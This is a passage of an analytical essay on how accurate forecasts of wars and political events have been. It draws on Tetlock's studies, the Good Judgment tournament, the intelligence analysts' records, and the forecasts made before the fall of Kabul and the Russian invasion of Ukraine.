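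Ideology did matter in combination with thinking style. Moderate foxes scored best, as LeCompte notes in *Expert Political Judgment*, and hedgehogs predicted too much change. The worst scores came from hedgehogs with extreme views making long-range forecasts in their own specialty. Their knowledge seems to have made their forecasts worse, perhaps by giving them more arguments for what they already thought.

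The experts' errors were partly partisan overconfidence. They were too certain of outcomes that their side had argued for, which meets half of the definition, and they defended those predictions afterward. But they did not always want what they predicted. Conservatives who thought the Soviet Union was permanent would have been delighted to see it go. They had argued for years that it was strong and could not reform, which supported the military spending they favored. Forecasters who expected an easy war in Iraq in 2003 both wanted that outcome and had argued for it, so their errors cannot show which mattered more. In the Soviet case, the argument seems to have mattered more than the wish.

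The study also does not support the idea that one political side is more prone to the fault. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that the average hedgehog forecast differed little from the average fox forecast, because pessimistic and optimistic hedgehogs cancelled each other out. A president would have received reasonable advice on average by consulting hedgehogs of both kinds, but not by consulting only those from the president's own party.

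Even foxes did not beat the simple rules. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine many scenarios in detail, more foxes than hedgehogs gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. An open-minded person can find something plausible in every story. Hedgehogs also occasionally made bold calls that turned out to be right. Tschoegl and Armstrong, one of whom had worked as a forecaster at a bank, think this is why clients, who want to hear the extremes, consult them.

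Television producers may also prefer confident forecasts. Tetlock asks his interviewer to imagine choosing between a guest who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years and one who thinks the status quo will probably continue. Producers book the first, so the public hears more confident forecasts of collapse than experts as a whole would give.

### Were the questions too hard?

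The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the book, thinks it is unfair to experts. In Econlib (2005) he notes that Tetlock excluded questions that experts would have found dumb. Experts find a question dumb when they all know the answer, and those are the questions on which they would most outperform random guessing. Caplan added in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock also made it too easy to do well by guessing at random, by sorting the possible answers into sensible categories in advance. Caplan thinks the book shows that experts are overconfident about matters on which they disagree, but not that they are wrong about the core of their subject. He also thinks laymen are far worse.

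The choice of questions can greatly affect an expert's score. Suppose an expert scores 0.24 on hard yes-or-no questions, against the chimp's 0.25. If she also answers an equal number of easy questions, such as whether Canada will have a military coup this year, and scores 0.01 on them, her average falls to 0.125, half the chimp's, even though she is no better at the hard questions.

Tetlock largely accepts this. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and that the book did not show them to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. Harford (2026) still repeats the comparison in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writing that the specialists were "barely more predictive." British campaigners for leaving the European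 Union cited the book as a reason to ignore economists, which Tetlock called a "somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. But he does not accept that easier questions are simply fairer. He and his colleagues write that nobody needs to be a genius to see that North Korea was likelier than Iceland to build a nuclear weapon, so a test full of such pairs would make every forecaster look good.

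Caplan's objection holds against the chimp comparison but not against much of the rest of Tetlock's findings. Adding easy questions would not obviously put experts ahead of simple rules, because a rule that always predicts no change would also score extremely well on them. The objection also doesn't explain the gap between foxes and hedgehogs, since both faced the same kinds of question. Caplan himself accepts that experts are overconfident on disputed matters. This is the finding that applies to wars, because experts are rarely asked whether a government will fall until some of them think it might.

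### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

One small part of Tetlock's project did use questions chosen to give experts a fair chance. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Such changes happen slowly and often with some warning. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

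India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions also ended in change, including those on Russia and Georgia, Russia and Ukraine, and Serbia and Kosovo. The table pools the three time spans. The skill scores are calculated from the published averages.

| Topic and group | Brier score | Skill against the base rate | Share of forecasts above 50% that came true |
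|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 56% | 77% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 25% | 55% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 24% | 76% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 28% | 73% |

Specialists on nuclear weapons clearly beat the generalists. Both groups were well calibrated, but the specialists were better at discrimination. They also raised fewer false alarms, though people who study a danger might be expected to exaggerate it. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and everyone's accuracy declined about two and a half times as fast as the time span grew.

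The paper does not establish why the two topics differ. A plausible reason is that a nuclear program takes years and leaves evidence that specialists can interpret, while a war or the fall of a government can move a border within weeks. If so, the discouraging border result is the better guide to fast-moving wars.

Most forecasters also failed to account for how risk accumulates over time. A constant 10% risk per five years comes to 41% over 25 years. Forecasters who started at 10% or more usually set their probabilities too low for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to calculating this correctly.

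These results come from very small samples, with only four nuclear specialists among the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among the 34 in 1997. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered on a scale with 10-point steps, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and his colleagues concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period. The specialists' lead held, and grew slightly, when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon.

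In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for the other forecasters. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a weapon had been used before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Tetlock and his colleagues suggest scoring forecasts of rare disasters with a logarithmic rule instead, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. When a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1% and 10% get similar Brier scores (0.98 and 0.81), but the logarithmic rule gives them 4.6 and 2.3, so the 1% forecast scores twice as badly.

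Hasty answers from 47 people could not show whether anyone is reliably good at this kind of forecasting. Finding out took thousands of forecasters and frequent feedback, in research that American intelligence agencies began funding in 2011.

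## The Good Judgment tournament and the scoring of officials

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. It paid five university groups to predict the sort of events that intelligence analysts follow, and the group with the best Brier score won. The groups could use any methods they liked, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which members of the winning group helped to write. Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others ran the winning group, the Good Judgment Project. It had no statistical models for most of the questions and relied on volunteers. After two years its lead was so large that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups.

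The volunteers were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. Nearly all had a university degree, about four in five were men, and most were American. The project paid them $150 to $250 a year for answering at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy.

### Training and teamwork

Tetlock's earlier study found that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, but it could not show whether teaching people to think differently would improve their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project could test this because it assigned volunteers to training and teams at random. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years.

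In the first year, some volunteers received no training. Others spent about 45 minutes learning either to imagine more possible futures or to reason about probability. The probability course taught them to look for base rates, to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence. Separately, the project had some volunteers work alone, some work alone but see how others had answered, and some work in online teams of up to 25. Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped more. Teams did best, followed by people who could see others' answers, then people who worked entirely alone.

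The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2, so the table shows half their figures.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
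| Team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, untrained people working alone did only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. Teamwork helped most near the end, when members had news to share. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so these averages cover different questions for different people, but the benefits of training and teamwork remained when Mellers and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty.

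### Pooling the forecasts

The project then combined the volunteers' forecasts into one. Its best method gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the average away from 50%, a step called extremizing.

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people have separate pieces of evidence that lead each of them to say 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, which is too timid. A common formula for correcting this is

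t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average forecast, t is the adjusted one, and a sets how hard to push. With a = 1 nothing changes. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%.

If the two people had read the same news report, 70% would have been right, and pushing the forecast higher would have worsened the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. Forecasters following a war often depend on the same few reporters and maps, so a formula fitted to a wide mix of questions may push their combined forecast too far.

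In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimate how much each step improved accuracy. Training improved it by about 10%, as did working in teams or prediction markets. The largest gain, 35% over a simple average, came from weighting and extremizing the forecasts, which did not require the volunteers to know anything more. The researchers attribute roughly another 10% of the project's advantage over its rivals to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. The project's best methods put the forecast on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days, and beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%.

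### The top 2%

After the first year, the project took its 60 best performers, about 2% of the volunteers, called them superforecasters, and put them in five teams of 12. Aldous's simulations showed that some leaders of a large contest are merely lucky, and lucky people should fall back toward the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters instead kept up their accuracy two years in a row. Their first-week scores in the second year were about as good as the last-week scores of untrained people working alone. Researchers now use superforecasters as the human standard for judging AI.

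It is less clear why the superforecasters stayed so good. They made 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 for ordinary teams, so they were probably quicker to notice when news or the passage of time had changed the odds. They also had excellent teammates and a flattering title. Because the project gave the whole group this treatment at once, there were no equally good forecasters without it to compare them with. Tetlock and colleagues said they planned experiments to test how well superforecasters would have done without the label.

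### When the volunteers were nearly certain

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, examined 494,552 forecasts made over three years by 2,860 ordinary volunteers, excluding the superforecasters. On average, the volunteers gave their favored answer a 65.4% chance, and it was right 63.3% of the time. That gap is about 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for the experts Tetlock had studied earlier. Among the volunteers, the gap was 4.3 points for untrained people working alone and 0.7 for trained teams. Training mainly lowered people's confidence, and teamwork mainly improved their accuracy.

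The volunteers were less well calibrated when they were nearly sure. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) that in the tournament's early data, events given a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. Moore and colleagues, using all three years of data, put the figure at 90%. These forecasts therefore failed two or three times as often as they should have. Moore and colleagues also found that forecasts of 100% came true only 84% of the time. Most of the error came from people who were certain too early. Mellers and colleagues found that forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when volunteers made them in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

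Moore and colleagues suspect that clear scoring and prompt feedback kept the volunteers well calibrated, as they do for weather forecasters. But the volunteers were well calibrated from the start and did not improve with years of experience, which counts against feedback as the explanation. The volunteers also had little to gain from bold claims, unlike experts who appear on television or sell books.

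### The questions about wars and leaders

IARPA asked many questions about conflict, but neither Mellers and colleagues nor Moore and colleagues score them separately. Their calibration figures combine questions about invasions with questions about exchange rates and elections. IARPA also avoided questions about outcomes it thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the governments it asked about were mostly ones that somebody thought might be in trouble.

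The question list that Moore and colleagues published as a supplement shows how such questions tended to turn out. Going by the closing dates, about 30 asked whether a leader would be out of office by a given date, and seven of the leaders were. Only one of the seven, President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine, was fleeing an uprising, and IARPA had opened the question about him on February 5, 2014, about two weeks before he fled. Three questions in 2011 and 2012 asked whether foreign forces would attack or enter Iran within months, and another asked whether Iran would blockade the Strait of Hormuz before 2014. None of these things happened. Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, was still in office when a question about him closed on March 31, 2013, but the army removed him that July. A forecaster who leaned toward "no change" would have done well on this list but would have missed Yanukovych's fall.

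Mellers and colleagues describe a question IARPA asked in September 2011 about whether there would be a deadly confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, the same score a steady forecast of 15% would have received. Untrained people working alone did a little better, at 0.66.

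The best forecasters had done nothing obviously wrong. They applied the right method to an event that it initially gave a one-in-five chance. Starting from that 20%, the formula for questions with a deadline gives about 4% with 20 days left.

### Canada's cautious analysts

Intelligence agencies seldom score their own forecasts, but one Canadian unit kept the records needed to do so. From March 2005 to December 2011, the 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat gave their forecasts probabilities from 0 to 10 out of 10, which appeared only in internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, had outside experts check what happened and scored 1,514 of the forecasts.

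The analysts did extremely well. They were on the right side of 50% on 94% of the forecasts, and their average Brier score was 0.074:

0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074

The analysts' score was 69% better than the 0.240 they would have got by forecasting the base rate every time. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts.

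They were also underconfident: their probabilities were too close to 50%, by about 8 percentage points on average. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with the extremizing formula. Setting a to 2.2 worked best, which turns 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. This cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 points to 4.2. However, Mandel and Barnes fitted the formula to the same forecasts they tested it on, and they warn other agencies against copying it without studying their own records. They also tried a version that used only the points on the unit's scale, in which 9 out of 10 becomes 10 out of 10. Adopting that practice would be risky for an agency, because a single wrong forecast made with certainty receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule.

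The analysts chose what to forecast, so they may have filled their reports with safe predictions. Mandel and Barnes argue against this because the analysts were more underconfident on the forecasts that coders rated as harder, whereas easy questions usually produce the most underconfidence. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, their follow-up study of 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely," again found underconfidence and no sign that easy topics explained the accuracy.

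The forecasts left out of the score are harder to dismiss. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, and another group, 16% of the total, used words such as "could" that were too vague to translate into numbers. Adding back the first group raised the average Brier score to 0.090, and adding back the second raised it to 0.097, both still very good. But Mandel and Barnes scored each unknown outcome as 0.5, which limits the penalty to 0.25 and so cannot reveal a bad miss. They also give no separate score for the 2011 uprisings, which brought down rulers in Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, all in the unit's region, so the good average could include a serious failure on those few questions.

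### Quick answers from 1,894 officials

Friedman found the opposite bias in a much larger group. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, mostly NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four defense colleges. Each participant judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for a total of 63,130 judgments. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

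When officials said there was a 90% chance that a statement was true, it was true 58% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The officials were about as overconfident as people recruited online who took the same survey. The volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were much better calibrated. In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Friedman says he has seen similar results among students and financial professionals.

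If a statement is true 58% of the time, saying 90% gives an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.58 × 0.01 + 0.42 × 0.81, or 0.346. Saying 58% gives 0.244, and saying 50% gives 0.25. Officials who said 90% therefore scored worse than if they had said 50%, even though they did know a little. Over the whole survey, 68% of officials scored worse than they would have by always saying 50%, and 96% would have done better by being less certain about everything.

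Officials were also more likely to be too sure that a statement was true than too sure that it was false. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points, while their 90% judgments were off by more than 30 points. Friedman's wording of the statements could have caused this difference, so he tested reversed versions. Half the officials estimated the chances that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010. The other half estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such pairs, they added up to 110% on average, and 244 pairs exceeded 100%.

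If half of a group is asked whether a government will fall by June and the other half whether it will survive until then, each half may overestimate the probability of the outcome it was asked about. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or tend to agree with what they are asked. He recommends comparing several explanations at once. In 2002, American analysts focused on whether Iraq had bought aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets, and the analysts might have been less sure if they had compared both uses.

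This bias is different from partisan overconfidence. The officials overrated whichever possibility the question named, and Friedman's data do not show what they hoped was true. Even analysts who don't care either way could overestimate the chance that the enemy is about to collapse if that is the only possibility their government asks about.

### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman showed a random group of 689 officials how overconfident earlier participants had been, and told them that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The explanation took about two minutes to read. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not see it. Its average confidence fell from about 78% to 73%, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

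The effect is large for two minutes' work, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 the officials would have scored by always saying 50%. The explanation closed about 40% of the gap between their original score and 0.25. It made them less confident without noticeably helping them tell true statements from false ones. Each official took the survey once, so Friedman could not tell whether the lesson lasted. The Good Judgment Project's hour of training still reduced overconfidence months later, although its volunteers were also getting regular scores.

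### Why the two records differ

The Canadian analysts wrote about countries they knew well, could choose which forecasts to make, and consulted colleagues, and a manager reviewed each forecast. Friedman's officials answered someone else's questions from memory, on subjects ranging from oil exports to refugees. Mandel and Barnes think the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to skeptical readers. A simpler explanation is that they knew more than the officials. As Mandel remarks in Policy Options, it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. People who pick the right side 94% of the time can be overconfident by at most 6 points on average, compared with 42 points for people who are right 58% of the time.

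But review and editing do not guarantee caution. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was also a written document that several agencies had reviewed, and it was far too certain. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Another study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. The Canadian result may reflect the skill of one unit as much as the quality of written intelligence in general.

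Friedman acknowledges that his survey measures first impressions, since officials put much more effort into real decisions. He argues that first impressions matter because they influence later analysis and because officials often have to act quickly. He notes that senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. But the survey cannot show how much of the overconfidence remains when officials have staff, secret reports and colleagues who disagree.

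Only about 2,500 of the judgments were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and the rest were about existing facts. Officials were even more overconfident on the forecasts, but Friedman warns that those questions may have been harder. The survey had just over 250 questions, and hundreds of officials answered the same ones, so it provides far fewer than 63,130 independent tests. If a few statements were unusually misleading, they would have misled whole classes.

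Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to consider a figure closer to 60% than 90%, and those who think it unlikely to consider one closer to 40% than 10%. This would have helped the people he surveyed but made the Canadian analysts less accurate, because their forecasts needed to move the other way. It is also poor advice for questions such as whether a government will fall this month. Few governments do, even under attack, so an official who raised a sensible 10% to 40% would usually add error. Correcting a forecaster requires a record of their errors on similar questions, and few officials have one when they must judge within days whether an allied government will hold, as American officials had to in Kabul in August 2021.

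## Kabul in 2021, Kyiv in 2022 and Damascus in 2024

President Joe Biden announced in April 2021 that American troops would leave Afghanistan, where they had fought the Taliban since 2001. That summer, American officials kept shortening their estimates of how long the Afghan government would last without American troops, which had initially been as long as two years. On June 23, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a new assessment that the government could fall as soon as six months after the withdrawal ended. On August 10, the *Washington Post* reported that military officials thought Kabul could fall within 90 days, and that some expected it within a month. The Taliban took the city five days later, and President Ashraf Ghani fled. The last American soldiers left on August 30, about two weeks after the government fell.

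A warning that a city "could" fall within 90 days is not exactly wrong if the city falls within five, but a reader who assumed the risk was spread evenly over that period would have put the chance of it falling in the first five days at only about 6%. Each new estimate moved in the right direction but not far enough. A forecaster whose revisions all go the same way is probably revising too slowly.

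Biden was further off on July 8, when he compared 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops with about 75,000 Taliban and called a complete Taliban takeover "highly unlikely." If that meant the same as "almost certainly not" on Kent's scale, or 2% to 12%, his squared error was between 0.77 and 0.96. Biden had argued for the withdrawal, which was easier to defend if the Afghan government would survive it, so this looks like partisan overconfidence. The intelligence estimates were more pessimistic than Biden's but still predicted a slower collapse than the one that happened. On August 18, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that neither he nor anyone else had seen anything to indicate a collapse in 11 days.

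### Would Russia invade?

A few months later, Russia massed troops around Ukraine. American intelligence agencies correctly warned the public that it was preparing to invade, but most outside experts disagreed. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, an article published in October 2023, surveyed what scholars and think-tank analysts had written between late 2021 and the invasion on February 24, 2022. Most thought a full-scale invasion was improbable, many because they believed the consequences for Russia would be too severe. They pointed to the difficulty of occupying Ukraine, Western sanctions, and the danger that a long war would turn Russians against President Vladimir Putin. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War listed the risks Putin would face and forecast that he was "very unlikely" to invade.

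The experts were largely right about how much the war would harm Russia, and Russia's government had access to the same information. But the experts wrongly assumed that Putin would weigh it as they did. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quick victory is worth 10 to the Kremlin, a long war −20, and not invading 0. If the chance of a quick victory is 40%, invading is worth 4 − 12 = −8, and a sensible leader would not invade. If the leader believes the chance is 90%, invading seems to be worth 9 − 2 = 7. An expert who judges the harm correctly will still make the wrong forecast if she uses her own 40% instead of the leader's 90%.

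The article calls this Kremlin error "misplaced certainty" and cites some good evidence for it. Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, where Western governments froze them soon after the invasion. People who expected harsh sanctions would presumably have moved the money. Defectors from the Russian government also describe a culture in which officials told their superiors what they wanted to hear. The article's other explanation is that Putin had become more willing to take risks since the mid-2000s. This is harder to test, because a leader who likes to gamble will often act the same way as one who misjudges the odds. The article acknowledges that its own authors had also thought an invasion unlikely, and that there were few signs of either trait beforehand.

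Forecasting sites did somewhat better than the experts but were not confident either. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus gave a 44% chance of an invasion at the end of January. Manifold, where people bet play money, was at 36% on February 14. Insight Prediction, a small real-money market, reached only 78% on the eve of the war. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes Insight Prediction's founder as saying that a single trader had bought most and perhaps all of the "no" shares, which can hold down the price when few others are trading.

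Several commentators were right about either the invasion or the fighting, but not both. The strategist Edward Luttwak wrote that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, and concluded that Putin would not try. Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, expected the invasion but thought Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, put the chance of an invasion at 65% on February 2, when Metaculus was at 49%, and raised it to 95% just before the war. But he expected Ukrainians to put up little resistance.

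The pattern makes sense if all three assumed that Putin saw the military situation as they did. A forecaster who assumed this would predict war if they thought conquest would be easy and peace if they thought it would be hard. To get both answers right, a forecaster had to believe that Ukraine could resist and that Putin did not realize this.

### "Basically over in a day or so"

The next question was how long Ukraine would hold. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the strategy scholars Cohen and O'Brien (2024) collected 181 pieces of published analysis. They found broad agreement that Russia would surround or seize Kyiv within days and defeat Ukraine's army within weeks. The table gives some of the forecasts they quote or report, including one from a CSIS publication.

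| Date | Where it appeared | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 17, 2021 | CSIS | Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours" |
| Dec. 9, 2021 | *New York Times* | Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes |
| Dec. 30, 2021 | *Financial Times* | Russia could overrun Ukraine's army "in weeks" |
| Jan. 29, 2022 | *The Economist* | Russia could perhaps reach Kyiv as easily as American troops reached Baghdad in 2003 |
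| Early Feb. 2022 | Milley, to members of Congress | Kyiv could fall within 72 hours |
| Feb. 10, 2022 | NBC News | Russia could cause such confusion that the war is "basically over in a day or so" |

Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv, stalled, and retreated after about five weeks. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King reminded the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, that senators had been told Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Berrier replied that the agencies had done a great job, referring to their prediction of the invasion.

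Cohen and O'Brien blame the way analysts measured strength. The analysts counted aircraft, tanks and missiles, in which Russia was far ahead, and said little about morale, supply or corruption in the Russian army. When they mentioned corruption, it was usually Ukraine's. They treated Russia's air campaign in Syria as proof of skill but gave Ukraine little credit for eight years of fighting Russian-backed forces in its eastern Donbas region. Troop numbers were also less lopsided than they looked. By one detailed estimate from January 2022, Russia's strike force had at most about 100,000 troops, while Ukraine's army alone had around 150,000.

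The study also describes a small, closed profession in which 10 to 20 analysts, nearly all of them Russia specialists, dominated the debate. Major think tanks published fewer than five reports that considered a war from Ukraine's side. People who had worked with Ukrainian soldiers tended to be more optimistic. A note in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation 4.4* (2024), which reprints parts of the study, names two retired American generals, Ben Hodges and Mark Hertling, as considerably more optimistic than most analysts. In his foreword, the historian Hew Strachan says that British officers who trained Ukrainian troops sent reports home, but the government filed them as diplomacy and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight.

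The study quotes the most striking sentences from 181 pieces but doesn't report how many of the pieces predicted a quick defeat. Nearly all of the quoted sentences describe what Russia "could" do, and hardly any give a probability, so nobody can score most of them.

Analysts of the Russian military have also defended themselves. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022), written by one of them, concedes that the Russian army did much worse than most of them expected, but warns against drawing sweeping conclusions about its strength. Russia's plan partly supports this defense. According to Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12 Battle of Kyiv*, Russian planners thought that Ukraine's leaders would flee or be captured and that most Ukrainians were too apathetic to resist. To keep the plan secret, they gave front-line units their orders only hours before the attack.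 Analysts who had studied how Russia's army trained and equipped itself may have understood fairly well what it could do with time to prepare.

Cohen and O'Brien reply that Russia's supply failures and exposed armored columns had little to do with Putin's political mistakes. They add that before the war analysts praised the plan to attack from several directions at once, and afterward criticized it. Even if the plan was the weak point, a forecast that Kyiv will fall in days depends on the plan too, so forecasters should have allowed for a bad one.

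Another defense of the analysts is that Kyiv nearly fell. On the first day, Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, just outside the city, and Ukrainian national guardsmen held them off long enough to prevent a quick advance into the capital. Cohen and O'Brien dismiss this defense and say the analysts "were not nearly right; they were simply wrong." That seems too harsh. The fight at the airport is a reason to think that the chance of Kyiv falling was well above zero, and a forecast of 40% would have been reasonable, but it doesn't justify near certainty. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), a response to the study, argues that wars are inherently hard to predict, which is also a good reason not to predict one to the hour.

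Many of the Western analysts who wrongly expected Kyiv to fall sympathized with Ukraine, so partisan wishes do not explain the error well. But some had argued against arming Ukraine on the grounds that weapons would make no difference, and Cohen and O'Brien think Pentagon research funding discouraged experts from playing down Russia's strength. As with the conservatives whose forecasts about the Soviet Union Tetlock studied, the analysts' earlier arguments seem to have influenced them more than their wishes did.

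### What the Metaculus crowd expected

Every few weeks, Astral Codex Ten recorded Metaculus's probabilities that Kyiv would fall by April 1, 2022, and that Russia would take at least three of six big cities (Kyiv, Kharkiv, Odesa, Lviv, Mariupol and Kherson) by June 1. Neither happened.

| Date in 2022 | Kyiv falls by April 1 | Squared error | Three of six cities fall by June 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
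| Feb. 28 | 69% | 0.476 | 71% | 0.504 |
| March 14 | 14% | 0.020 | 70% | 0.490 |
| March 21 | 2% | 0.0004 | 53% | 0.281 |
| April 18 | closed | – | 5% | 0.0025 |
| A steady forecaster | 30% | 0.09 | 30% | 0.09 |

The crowd's forecast for Kyiv was bad at first and excellent three weeks later. How it compares with the steady forecaster depends on the start date. If the forecast moved in straight lines between the recorded dates, its average squared error from February 28 to April 1 was about 0.088, practically the same as the steady forecaster's 0.09. Starting from the first day of the war, when the crowd went as high as 90%, raises its average to about 0.15.

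The comparison is a little unfair, because it is easy to choose 30% after Kyiv has held. If the city had fallen, the squared error would have been 0.49 for 30% and only 0.10 for 69%. Before the event, 69% was the better forecast if the true chance was above 49.5%, halfway between the two, and 30% was better if it was below. We can't tell from one outcome which was the case. The steady forecaster does show what a doubtful person could have gained by ignoring the general alarm. Some people were more doubtful at the time, and a similar question on Manifold stood at 54% on February 28, for a squared error of 0.29.

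### Updating well or following the news?

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) noted that the Kyiv forecast had fallen almost every day, and asked whether that was suspicious. Forecasters who expect tomorrow's probability to be lower should lower it today, just as investors who expect a stock to keep falling should sell now. The blog suggested that people may have been slow to accept the evidence, or that Ukrainian propaganda was gradually persuading them. The forecasting site's method could also have caused a delay, because its community forecast is a median of users' predictions that gives recent ones more weight but still includes old ones.

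One of the blog's readers pointed out that the forecast should have declined anyway as the deadline approached. If the daily risk had stayed constant, a forecast of 69% with 32 days left would have fallen to 48% on March 14 and 33% on March 21. The crowd's forecasts on those dates were 14% and 2%, so the passage of time explains only part of the drop.

Part of the rest of the decline may have come from forecasters learning, as Kyiv held out, that Russia's army was weaker than they had thought. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that the army has a 10% chance of taking Kyiv each day, and 30% sure that it cannot take the city at all. On February 28, her forecast that Kyiv will fall by April 1 is 68%. If she learns nothing except that Kyiv is still holding, her forecast should be 30% on March 14 and 14% on March 21. Each day that Kyiv holds leaves less time for it to fall and makes it less likely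 that the army can take it. The crowd's forecast fell faster than hers would have, as it should have, because the crowd could also see Russian columns stuck on the roads. A trader who had bet on a related Polymarket question wrote in Astral Codex Ten's comments that the price moved mostly when people realized how badly the Russian advance in the north was going.

On this question, the crowd seems to have updated reasonably well from a poor starting point, but its 14% forecast makes its judgment look better than it was. *Ukraine Post 7 Prediction Market Update*, a blogger's review from late March, lists two other Metaculus questions about the fall of Kyiv. In mid-March, when the crowd gave the city a 14% chance of falling by April 1, it gave 39% for June 1 and 45% for the end of the year. The April and June forecasts implied similar daily risks, roughly 0.8% and 0.6%. The crowd mostly thought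 that Russia would need longer than the 18 days left on the April question. Although the two forecasts reflected similar beliefs, the squared error was 0.02 for April and 0.15 for June. By late March, the June and end-of-year forecasts had dropped to 3% and 9%, and both questions later resolved "no."

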